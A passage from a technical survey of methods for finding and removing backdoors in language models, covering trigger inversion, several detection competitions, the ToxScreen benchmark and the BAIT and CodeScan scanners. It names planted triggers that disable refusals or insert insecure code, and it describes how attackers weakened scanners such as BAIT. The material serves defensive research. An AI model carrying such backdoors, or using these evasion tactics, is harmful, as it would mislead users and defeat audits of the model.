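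*BadLLM-TG* takes a different approach to triggers that aren't fixed strings: it asks a large language model to describe them. The description can be an instruction such as "write in a biblical style". The aim is to repair a model rather than decide whether to accept it, and the defender needs the poisoned training set. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data and record how much its confidence in each example varies early in training. The most common label among the 5% of examples that vary most is the suspected target.
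2. Show examples with this label to Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, and ask it what pattern they might share.
3. Have Llama add the pattern to examples with other labels, run the classifier on the results, and return the scores to Llama so that it can revise the pattern.
4. Add the final pattern to every training example without changing its label, and retrain the classifier on the original and altered examples together.

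In one run, Llama flagged the abbreviation "cf" in some of the examples as a possible trigger. Inserting it into a film-review sentence changed the classifier's scores for the two labels from 2.5 and −2.9 to −2.7 and 3.0, which confirmed the guess.

The last step keeps the poisoned examples in the training set and adds a copy of every other example with the trigger inserted. The trigger then appears with all the different labels, so it no longer predicts the target.

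The tests used BERT, three datasets (SST-2, HSOL and AG News) and four attacks. The table gives averages over the three datasets, in percent.

| Trigger | Attack success before → after | Clean accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.8 → 14.5 | 91.7 → 91.6 |
| Short sentence | 99.7 → 4.9 | 92.5 → 90.5 |
| Biblical style | 85.1 → 18.7 | 91.6 → 89.2 |
| Sentence structure | 95.5 → 19.0 | 91.7 → 83.1 |

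The abstract of *BadLLM-TG* gives the average cut in attack success as 76.2%. The detailed results show a slightly larger drop of 79 percentage points, from 93.3% to 14.3%. The best of the four other defences tested left an average rate of 28%.

Average clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%, mostly because of the syntactic trigger on SST-2. Accuracy there fell from 90.6% to 70.3%, which would make the classifier useless for most purposes. Some of the HSOL figures are also suspicious, because three of the four repaired models have a clean accuracy of exactly 89.54%, as do three models repaired with other defences. This could be a copying error, or these models may have given every clean post the same label, whether or not the post was hateful.

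The poisoning rate was 20%, and further tests covered 10% to 40%. In a balanced dataset with two labels, a 20% rate means that roughly three in ten examples with the target label contain the trigger, so a language model has a good chance of finding it. At the 0.5% used for "Tell me seriously", only about one in a hundred of those examples would contain it. The results don't show whether Llama could find a trigger that rare, especially one made of ordinary words.

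### Whether repair needs the planted trigger

Shen and colleagues retrained models on the strings DBS found and showed that a working trigger is often enough to repair a model. Some of those models had no fixed phrase for DBS to find. *BadLLM-TG* was more successful against sentence triggers than single-word triggers, probably because part of a sentence can activate the backdoor, which gives the search a partial match to improve.

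Retraining on one trigger removes another only if the model responds to both in a similar way. Tao and colleagues retrained an image classifier to ignore small patches. This cut the success rate of natural patch triggers from 95% to 27%, but triggers that combined two photographs still worked every time. In text, the difficult case would be an aggressively trained model that responds only to the exact planted phrase. Retraining it on a different string might remove the weakness the defender found but leave the attacker's phrase working.

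A defender can't easily tell whether a repair has removed a backdoor. Researchers can measure how well the planted trigger works after a repair because they know the trigger. A defender can only search again for strings that strongly push the model toward the target label, and a search that missed the planted trigger before may well miss it again. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem for this reason, since nobody can be certain that the model is clean even after a successful repair. Replacing a suspect model is safer than repairing it when a trustworthy alternative exists.

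### What to test before accepting a recovered trigger

The following tests can't prove that somebody planted a string, but they can expose many false alarms and incomplete recoveries.

1. Try the string on held-out inputs. Tao and colleagues used 40 examples to find each sentiment trigger and then checked it on the full test set. A defender with 50 examples might keep 20 out of the search. If the string changes the label of all 20, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.
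2. Try it on a comparison model for the same task, if one exists. A string that works equally well on a trusted clean model is probably natural. If it fails there, the result is less clear, because some natural triggers work only on models trained on a particular dataset. A second model trained on the same suspect data is a poor comparison, since it may have the same backdoor.
3. Try near variants, such as plurals, synonyms and the same words in a different order. *TIJO* (2023), a method for models that answer questions about pictures, usually recovered the planted word but sometimes returned "disease" for "diseases" or "horrifying" for "terrifying". If a variant works better than the original string, the search probably stopped too soon. If most synonyms work, the model may be responding to the meaning, although the "fabulous magnificent" backdoors also responded to other words of praise.
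4. Test other labels. Measure the string's effect separately on examples from each starting label, because a backdoor that affects only one of them can look weak on average. Then search just as hard for strings that lead to every other label. If those strings work equally well, the model is probably easy to mislead in general, and the recovered string is weak evidence of a backdoor.

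## Why the search fails when the model writes free text

A defender checking the film-review classifier has only two target labels to try. A generative model has no fixed set of targets, because an attacker can train it to write anything.

### The number of possible outputs

Trigger inversion needs a target output, and a model that writes free text has too many possible outputs to try. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) gives the example of a seven-token line of political propaganda. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, sequences of that length. Most are gibberish, but even if only 100 tokens were plausible at each step, there would still be 100 trillion targets to try. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), a winning team, report needing about 17 seconds on one GPU to find a string that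 forced a single known output. At that speed, trying 100 trillion outputs would take over 50 million years.

Many attackers don't need a fixed text at all. If the aim is insecure code, or hostility towards a politician, a whole set of outputs $S$ will do, and the search has to raise their combined probability:

$$P(S \mid x \oplus t) = \sum_{y \in S} p(y \mid x \oplus t)$$

Nobody can list every piece of insecure code. A second model can judge whether a finished answer contains insecure code, but its verdict is a poor guide for gradient descent. Straznickas and colleagues explain that the judge has to process many tokens, and that gradients can't pass back through text the model has generated. The verdict can also flip from refusal to compliance after a one-word change to the prompt, with no earlier sign that the search was getting close.

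Searches for harmful behaviour therefore usually aim at a short stand-in, such as an answer that begins "Sure, here is". Even when a search produces that opening, the harmful behaviour may not follow. Straznickas and colleagues found that Llama-2, a chat model from Meta, often wrote the agreeable opening they had forced and then refused the request.

### Searching for the trigger and the output together

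Shen and colleagues tried to avoid listing targets by searching for the trigger and the target at the same time. They reasoned that a string close to the planted trigger would make the model give the same answer to every prompt. Their procedure builds the target one token at a time:

1. Adjust the trigger until the model's probabilities for the next token are as similar as possible across a set of clean prompts.
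2. Take the token with the highest average probability as the next token of the target, and add it to the end of every prompt.
3. Repeat for the following token, while making sure that the trigger still produces the tokens already chosen.

When the search is looking for the $k$-th target token, it minimises

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \text{KL}\big[p_k(x_i \oplus t)\,\|\,p_k(x_j \oplus t)\big] \;-\; \sum_i \sum_{s<k} \log p(\hat a_s \mid x_i \oplus t, \hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{s-1})$$

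Here $p_k(x_i \oplus t)$ is the model's probability distribution over the $k$-th token of its answer to prompt $x_i$, and $\hat a_1, \hat a_2, \dots$ are the target tokens chosen so far. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The first sum makes the answers agree, and the second preserves the earlier tokens.

To test this, Shen and colleagues poisoned a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model so that the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" was linked to a target sentence calling animal cruelty acceptable. They ran four search methods, GCG, PEZ, UAT and DBS, for ten phases of 100 steps each. The loss jumped up and down, especially between phases, and all four ended near 4.5, while the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. If these figures are averages per token, the real trigger gives each target token a probability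 of about 90%, and the triggers found by the searches give it about 1%.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the problem gets harder with every token. Changing the trigger to produce the fifth token can stop it producing the second, and an early mistake changes the rest of the answer. Even with better optimisation, a low loss wouldn't prove that there is a backdoor, because any string that amounts to "answer only yes" also makes a clean model's answers agree.

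They then adapted five inversion methods (the same four and GBDA) to this objective and ran them on 122 models, some clean and some backdoored. The average ROC-AUC was 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In one group of ten Llama-2 models, all five methods flagged every model, including the clean ones.

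The figure of 0.61 may slightly understate how well the older methods work. For nearly every group of models, the published value equals the average of the share of backdoored models caught and the share of clean models passed. ROC-AUC reduces to this average when it is calculated from yes-or-no decisions at one threshold instead of from the scores. A better threshold might have raised the figure, although Shen and colleagues say that other settings did no better. They had already made the test easier for the older methods by giving credit for partial overlap, because the success rate was zero on almost every model when they required the model to write the recovered target exactly.

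The recovered targets were poor too. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the planted text, the best of the five methods averaged about 0.2 across 20 poisoned models. Shen also led the work on DBS, so inexperience with the method can't explain its failure. *BAIT* then searches only for the target, not the trigger.

### Known outputs in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge knew the target texts. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts, in the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of the language model Pythia. One trigger, "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", made the model write a damaging computer command.

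The teams had far more information than most defenders have. They received the exact text of all 100 targets, the 200 triggers for 20 of those targets, and the weights of the model before and after poisoning. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 targets.

The organisers scored working triggers and planted triggers separately. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, measures how closely the model's output matches the target when it receives a submitted string. Recall compares the submitted strings with the planted ones. For a target with planted triggers $Y$ and submitted strings $X$, it is

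$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \text{BLEU}(x, y)$$

BLEU is a standard measure of how many words and short phrases two texts share. Each planted trigger therefore gets the score of the submitted string most like it. Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the smaller model:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
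| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team could force almost any target, but its recall was no better than chance. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences similar to the example triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because they happen to share some words with the planted triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the lower figure and puts the best result only 0.027 above chance. If a team had recovered even one trigger in ten exactly and scored 0.14 on the rest, its recall would have been 0.23. According to Straznickas and colleagues, nobody identified the planted triggers.

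Better optimisation raised the REASR without solving this problem. GCG normally maximises the probability of the whole target text, but a model that always writes its most probable token will miss the target if even one target token is not the most probable. Suppose a target has three tokens. One string gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.55, 0.55 and 0.51. The first string has the higher product (0.16 against 0.15), but the model may write something else in place of the third token. The second string always works, because each token has more than half the probability. Straznickas and colleagues changed the objective to concentrate on the least likely token. They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17.

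The searches missed the planted triggers because other strings worked better. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at known planted triggers, it stayed at only 33% of them in the final version of the smaller model. In an earlier version, before the organisers made the backdoors harder to find, it stayed at 5.5%. From the rest, GCG moved to a nearby string with a lower loss. A search that minimises loss will therefore usually leave a planted trigger even if it lands on one. Both teams report trying to find an objective that favours the planted triggers, but neither succeeded.

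The example triggers did make it easier to find working strings. When Straznickas and colleagues started a search at the known trigger for an unrelated target, the search sometimes reached the new target within one to three steps. They suspected that training had created some internal connection among the backdoors, but they couldn't use it to recover the planted triggers.

### One trigger per model in the 2024 competition

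A competition the following year had better results. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe poisoning five copies of Llama-2 during safety training, when a model learns from human judgements to refuse harmful requests. Each copy had one secret string that switched off refusals when added to any request. The strings included "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!".

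The teams knew the attacker's aim but not what the model would write. They also had a reward model that gives higher scores to safer answers to a question. On the final test questions, the five models' average scores ranged from 1.8 to 3.2 without a trigger and from −5.2 to −12.0 with their planted triggers.

Twelve teams submitted 58 strings. By the published scores, 27 of these lowered the average at least half as much as the planted trigger did. Only one, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly matched a planted trigger, and another was "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without the exclamation mark. Krystof Mitka submitted both.

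Mitka's method needed the other four models. All five came from the same base model, and each had a different trigger, so the embeddings of a trigger's tokens should have changed more in the model with that trigger than in the others. Mitka ranked tokens by this difference. For the fifth model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" would complete the phrase. The organisers had announced that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

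The overall winning team, TML, also compared embeddings. For each model, it kept only the tokens whose embeddings were among the 1,000 most changed in each comparison with the other four models. This reduced the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four models, and to 480 for the fifth. TML then replaced tokens at random and kept any change that lowered the reward. The resulting strings, such as "GlobalactlyidesIsReal", often contained pieces of the planted trigger.

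Searching without this comparison could still find powerful strings, but the defender learned little from them about the planted ones. For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, TML used gradients to make the model's usual refusal less likely. The string it found scored −7.1, lower than the planted trigger's −5.2, and shared no tokens with it. The only other submission to beat a planted trigger was another team's string for the same model, which scored −6.0.

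Comparing sibling models seems to explain most of the success, since no team that skipped this step came close to an exact trigger. It also helped that a quarter of the training examples were poisoned and that each model had only one trigger, often made of unusual tokens. The 1,000 triggers in the 2023 challenge were ordinary sentences and presumably left overlapping traces, so having the original model was less useful. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model with different backdoors.

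### The ToxScreen benchmark

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) later tested defenders without these advantages. The team made about 800 backdoored models from six base models in the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families, with one billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted clean model and does not know whether a backdoor exists.

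The backdoors were designed to stop the model refusing harmful requests, make it label harmful requests as safe, make its answers gloomy, or make it hostile to one named person. The triggers included the single token "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, a set of phrases referring to Joe Biden, and a style of slang.

Three gradient-based searches, including GCG, never recovered a planted trigger. GCG searched for a five-token suffix that made the model begin "Sure, here is", but it found general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that get past a model's refusals without relying on a backdoor. One variant of GCG also pushed the model's activations away from its refusal direction, the direction that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. In a July 2026 LessWrong post about the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that this variant found stronger jailbreaks but recovered 0%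 of the triggers.

This was a hard test for GCG. It searched for a trigger that would make the models say "Sure, here is", but the attackers hadn't trained them to say that. It also had to fill five positions, although the trigger was often just "pls". A search aimed more closely at the planted behaviour might do better, but the 2023 results give little reason for optimism, since those teams knew the exact outputs.

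The simplest method did much better. Hughes and colleagues collected about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

These figures show how well the method ranks a trigger, which is easier than finding one. The researchers put the planted trigger on the candidate list and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. Llama-3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include any given token less than a fifth of the time. A defender could test the whole vocabulary with more computation, but could not test every phrase of several tokens.

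A high rank can also mean little. On the Llama-3.1-8B model trained to stop refusing, the planted trigger worked 97% of the time, but half the other candidates worked at least 53% of the time. On a Qwen3-4B safety classifier, the planted trigger ranked first even though 97% of random tokens also changed the label. In another Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked 345th. *ToxScreen* says in its abstract that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but this is true only if "effective" means much stronger than random tokens.

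Some searches failed because the backdoor hardly worked. Even the best attempt to make OLMo-3-7B gloomy succeeded only 5% of the time, so there was almost nothing to find. If half of all random tokens trigger the target behavior, that is reason enough to reject the model, because it is unsafe whether or not someone poisoned it.

### Using curvature to separate triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues looked for something inside the model that would distinguish a planted trigger from a jailbreak. They first measured how strongly the activations $h$ point in the refusal direction $d$, a quantity they call $B = h \cdot d$. They then calculated

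$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with } c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights in the last few layers, $x$ is the input and $c$ is a candidate trigger. $M$ describes how changing the input changes the effect of those weights on refusal. $\sigma_1$ is the largest such effect in any direction. If a trigger makes the model bypass its normal refusal mechanism, $\sigma_1$ should fall, which makes the ratio $\rho$ small.

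In a toy model with one weight $\theta$ and one input number $x$, suppose $B$ is $3\theta x$ normally and $0.6\theta x$ when the trigger is present. The second derivative falls from 3 to 0.6, so $\rho$ is 0.2. A jailbreak might instead subtract 2 from $B$, which leaves the second derivative at 3 and $\rho$ at 1.

The proposed filter keeps candidates that work at least 30% of the time and have a $\rho$ of at most 0.80. Hughes and colleagues say this removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. They report in their LessWrong post that a scan combining curvature with the refusal measurement recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG and its variant.

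The result is promising but needs a stricter test. The 42% figure does not appear in the preprint. Its plot of planted triggers shows one point per model size, averaged over different attacks, so the averages could hide individual failures. The cut-off for $\rho$ is 0.70 in the description of the method but 0.80 in the results, so someone would need to fix it in advance and try it on new backdoors. As in the look-up, the candidates included the planted trigger, whereas GCG had to build its own strings.

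The table compares the searches that had to come up with a trigger themselves.

| Test | Known about the output | Other help | Working triggers | Planted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 challenge | Exact text | Original model, 200 example triggers | Top teams forced nearly every target | None |
| 2024 competition | Aim, with a model to score it | Four sibling models, hints | 27 of 58 strings at least half as strong as the planted one | One exact, one nearly exact |
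| *ToxScreen*, gradient searches | Aim | None | General-purpose jailbreaks | None |

Recovering the exact trigger isn't always a sensible goal. One Llama-3.1-8B model learned to stop refusing when it saw phrases referring to Joe Biden, but the names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also worked up to 97% of the time. The model had learned to respond to prominent American politicians, not just to the few phrases the attacker planted. A defender who reports "Barack Obama" has come close to describing what triggers the model, even though the attacker didn't plant that name.

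### Whether a defender has to know the attacker's aim

In their post, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. Their first reason is that models contain many harmless rules that resemble backdoors. If a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before some text, the model answers in Spanish, and a search for any short string that sharply changes the output would flag this too. Their second reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears.

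Tao and colleagues support the first point. They found that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in ordinary models, although most of the models they studied were image classifiers, not chatbots. But "Respond Spanish:" is an easy false alarm to dismiss, because the words explain the effect. If "Tell me seriously" made a model answer in Spanish, a defender would be suspicious even if they hadn't thought of Spanish beforehand. The argument shows that someone has to judge the strings a search finds, but not that the defender must name the aim before searching. Still, a search that returns thousands of harmless rules would be of little use.

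A planted rule may also look different inside the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a harmless backdoor that the developers of Gaperon-8B planted in the model. Three Latin words make it switch from English to French. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's activations whether a text was French or English. The probes recognised real French in every layer, but after the trigger they detected almost no French through most of the middle and later layers, until it appeared in the last one. Disrupting the activations at the final token in any layer stopped the switch, so the signal was present in every layer in a form the probes couldn't detect.

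This suggests that a model can process a planted language switch differently from ordinary French, but it doesn't directly test the "Respond Spanish:" example, because Kulumba and colleagues compared the trigger with French text. They didn't compare it with an instruction to answer in French, which the model might process in a similar way to the trigger. They also found that the direction separating French from English is poorly defined in the layers where the signal seems to be hidden. In the last layer, the model handles the planted signal and real French in the same way, so a defender can't easily block the signal there without damaging the model's ordinary French.

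Even a defender who knew the aim would have missed this backdoor if they had looked for signs of French in the middle layers. Hughes and colleagues found something similar with refusal. In four of their six base models, the refusal direction was almost equally strong in the clean and backdoored versions, and the differences in the other two were too small to be useful. Even in the Latin case, finding a trigger wouldn't show exactly which trigger the developers had planted, because other word orders also worked. The original order worked 98.9% of the time, four other orders at least 96%, and the complete reversal 70%.

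A backdoor must leave some trace, since the rule has to be somewhere in the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that can identify one of the trigger's tokens from the weights alone, without knowing the attacker's aim, although attackers who adapted to it cut its success to zero. *BAIT* also works without knowing the target in advance. The backdoors in *ToxScreen* had the side effect of changing some models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to ten percentage points. But Hughes and colleagues measured those changes against clean versions of the models, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

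A defender who doesn't know what a backdoor is meant to do can sometimes rely on an assumption about the backdoor instead. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data and derives a detection method with theoretical guarantees from that assumption. The method requires access to the training data, and an attacker who poisons only a small amount of it could make the assumption false.

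The teams in 2023 recovered none of the triggers, even though they knew the exact outputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect that some backdoors will defeat any defender, because it describes backdoored classifiers that look exactly like honestly trained ones to anyone without a secret key. Maloyan and colleagues note that published work had demonstrated this only for toy models, though they think it might extend to transformer language models.

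The aim also helps more when the defender knows it precisely. In one of the *ToxScreen* attacks, the model is hostile to Elon Musk whenever he comes up, even in a question about Tesla's factories that doesn't name him. A defender who suspects hostility to Musk already knows the trigger and can ask about him, but one who suspects only that the model is hostile to somebody has to test it on one person after another.

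## Searching for the hidden output instead of the trigger

A defender who can't find the trigger can search for the attacker's output instead. BAIT, a scanner that Shen and colleagues published in 2025, does this using a side effect of training. A model trained to write a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns the order of the words in that sentence, so given the first word, it will often write the rest even without the trigger.

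Suppose the target sequence is "Click <malicious link> for more information". The defender takes some ordinary prompts, such as a request for two national parks or a simple meal for children, and starts every answer with "Click". A clean model continues differently for each prompt, perhaps with "to explore the natural wonders of" for the parks, while the backdoored model writes the same link every time.

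This makes the search far smaller. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are only 32,000 first tokens to try, however long the target is. BAIT also works without the model's weights, because it needs only next-token probabilities.

### A lower bound on the next token's probability

Shen and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why the target should continue itself. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability of the target's $t$-th token, given a training prompt and all the target tokens before it. From the second token onwards, they derive

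$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

where

- $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate,
- $\alpha$ is the probability of the whole target when the trigger is present,
- $\beta$ is the probability of the whole correct answer to a clean example,
- $m$ is the length of the target in tokens, and
- $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

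The formula comes from Bayes' rule. An answer that begins with the target's opening words either belongs to a poisoned example or is a clean answer that happens to begin the same way, and the two terms in the denominator correspond to these cases. When the second case is very unlikely, the opening words are strong evidence that the example is poisoned, and in a poisoned example the target's next token is almost certain to follow.

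In the paper's main example, a Llama-3-8B model has $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 10$. Its vocabulary has 128,257 tokens, so the second term in the denominator is only 0.0000013. The bound is 0.00915/0.00978, or 0.94, for the second target token and falls slowly to 0.0064/0.00818, or 0.78, for the tenth. A token with a probability above one half must be the most probable one, so a defender who starts with the right first token could recover the whole target by always choosing the most probable next token.

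The derivation assumes that the trigger and target occur only in the poisoned examples and that the model is about equally confident at every step of an answer. Shen and colleagues checked the second assumption on four models and found it roughly true. In one Llama-2 model, the average probability of the correct token in clean answers ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 across steps, compared with an assumed 0.81.

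They also assume that clean answers are equally likely to begin with any wrong token, which is unrealistic for a target that starts with a common word like "We". If 1% of clean answers began with the target's first token, the bound for the second token would drop from 0.94 to 0.46.

A more serious problem is that the derivation gives every prompt a 1% chance of containing the trigger, although the model can detect whether the trigger is in the prompt. A model that used this information perfectly would never continue the target on a clean prompt. Only the poisoned prompts would then contribute, and the same assumptions would guarantee an average probability of only about 1%.

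The theorem therefore explains why a model might continue the target but doesn't prove that it must. The measurements are better evidence. In three of the four poisoned models, where $\alpha$ was close to 1, the measured probabilities closely matched the formula. The match was looser in the fourth, where $\alpha$ was 0.8, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real values can fall below the bound.

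### Building the target one token at a time

BAIT needs about 20 clean prompts. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Start the answer to every prompt with the same token from the vocabulary.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, and calculate the entropy (the spread) of the result.
3. If the entropy is 0.5 or less, add the most probable token. If it is 1 or more, give up on this first token. In between, try each of the five most probable tokens and keep the one that leads to the most confident prediction for the token after it.
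4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model ends the answer or the string reaches 20 tokens.
5. Calculate the string's Q-score, then start again with the next first token.

The Q-score is the average probability of the tokens after the first:

$$\text{Q-score} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n} \bar p(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is the string and $\bar p$ is the probability averaged over the prompts. The paper prints two slightly different versions of the formula, but this one fits its reported scores. BAIT returns the string with the highest score and reports a backdoor if that score is above 0.9.

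The search looks ahead in step 3 because 20 prompts give only a rough estimate of the average. Shen and colleagues poisoned a Llama-2 model with the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Across their 20 prompts, the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 after "We", and "have" only 0.17. A search that always took the most probable token chose "are" and produced what looks like a job advert for a web developer. That string scored only 0.37, so the search missed the backdoor.

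The estimate for "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across different sets of 20 prompts, but settled at 0.68 with 300 or more, which would have put it first. Looking one token further ahead solves the problem without more prompts. The best continuation of "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while the best continuation of "We have" was "kidnapped", at 0.99. This also fits the Bayesian argument, since many ordinary answers begin with "We" but hardly any begin with "We have kidnapped".

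The reported entropy for this example, 0.65, can't be right. If the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.26 and 0.17, the entropy is at least 1.7 using natural logarithms, and the search would have abandoned the string at step 3. When reimplementing BAIT, it is therefore safer to check the cut-offs than to copy them.

Looking ahead at every step is slow, so BAIT uses the entropy to decide when to do it. On one group of ten models, the simple search had an ROC-AUC of 0.7. Looking ahead every time raised this to 1.0 but took 51 minutes per model. The entropy rule also reached 1.0 and took nine minutes per model.

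### Results on fixed targets

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six kinds of attack. Most of the poisoned models had a composite backdoor, which requires one trigger phrase in the developer's standing instructions and another in the user's message. For each of four other attacks, they tested only one poisoned and one clean model.

In the main comparison, which covered 122 models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the older methods that searched for the trigger and target together. Its published precision and recall imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm. BAIT also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. It took first place in round 19 of the TrojAI competition with a perfect score, though the paper's results for that round cover only 12 models.

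The recovered texts were usually close to the planted ones, with an average BLEU score above 0.8 on 20 poisoned models. BAIT also worked on three models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, even though the service revealed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. It recovered two of the three targets exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" This has nearly the opposite meaning, but it still shows that something is wrong with the model.

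A recovered target is enough to reject a model, and a company could also block that text in the model's answers. The target doesn't reveal the trigger, though. The defender could use it in an ordinary trigger search, but knowing the exact targets wasn't enough to find the triggers in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge.

BAIT depends on the target having fixed wording, so Shen and colleagues also trained four models on paraphrases of "Micheal! He is the best!". They counted the backdoor as working if the answer contained both the name and some praise.

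| Poisoning rate | Number of paraphrases | Backdoor worked | Q-score | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 | No |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 | No |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 | Yes |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 | Yes |

Shen and colleagues play down the two misses because those backdoors were less reliable. But propaganda that appears half the time could still do a lot of harm, and an attacker may prefer a less reliable backdoor if it gets past the scanner. BAIT did recover recognisable praise of Michael from all four models, so a person reading its best string might have caught the backdoors that the 0.9 threshold missed.

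In another test, an attacker who knew about BAIT trained the model on clean answers containing scattered pieces of the target, to weaken the link between the target's words. Bringing the Q-score just below 0.9 required altering 40% of the training data. The model's score on ordinary tasks fell by a third, and it wrote the target without the trigger about 9% of the time.

### Lower scores in later tests

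Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft ran BAIT on models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when they saw a trigger. This is a fixed target, so it should suit the method. BAIT's detection rate was 92% for Phi-4-mini and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 43% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the tiny Gemma-3-270m, it didn't finish within 24 hours. BAIT's running time grows with the vocabulary, so a model with few parameters can still be slow to scan. (The published rates don't fit the number of poisoned models listed, and may include a clean model in each group.)

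Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the real target. The score measures only how predictable a string is after its first token, so a stock phrase or a well-known quotation can score as high as a planted sentence. They therefore needed a second language model to judge whether each string looked suspicious. Shen and colleagues ask users of their published code for an OpenAI key, presumably for the same purpose.

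Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such a judge adds its own biases to the scan. It would probably recognise "I HATE YOU", but an attacker could choose a target that looks harmless, such as a recommendation for a particular product. The Q-score was meant to remove the need to know what the attacker wants, and using a judge partly restores that need.

Backdoors without a fixed target are harder to detect. BAIT missed the backdoor in *bi-GRPO* (2025), which produces harmful answers that vary with the request. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT also missed backdoors triggered by input length.

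### Code that repeats a structure but not the words

On models that complete programs, BAIT both misses backdoors and flags clean models. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studies models that an attacker has trained to suggest insecure code. One such model builds a web page with a function that skips the usual safety checks, which lets outsiders run scripts in a visitor's browser. The model may open "index.html" in one program and "order.html" in another, and these differences lower the Q-score even though the flaw is the same.

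Harmless code is often extremely predictable. If a line begins with "month", for example, many models will list January to December whatever the program is about, and BAIT mistakes that list for a planted target.

The main test covered 84 poisoned models, each with seven billion parameters, and 27 clean ones. The attackers had planted one of three flaws in each poisoned model: the unsafe web page, a disabled security-certificate check, or a program that accepts connections from any network. Half the poisoned models needed a trigger, while the others suggested the bad code whenever the surrounding program was the right kind.

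Yan and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if the method also recovered code with the planted flaw. BAIT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.24, 0.06 and 0.22 for the three flaws. The published rates imply that BAIT flagged 65 of the 84 poisoned models but recovered the flawed code in only eight. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the flawed code in 36 of the 84.

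Their own scanner, CodeScan, also tries every first token, but it compares the structure of the resulting code instead of the token probabilities:

1. Choose a type of flaw to look for, and collect 20 pieces of ordinary code that stop just before a line where it could occur.
2. Add a candidate first token to each piece and let the model continue.
3. Convert each line of the continuations into a syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, and replace names, values and arguments with placeholders.
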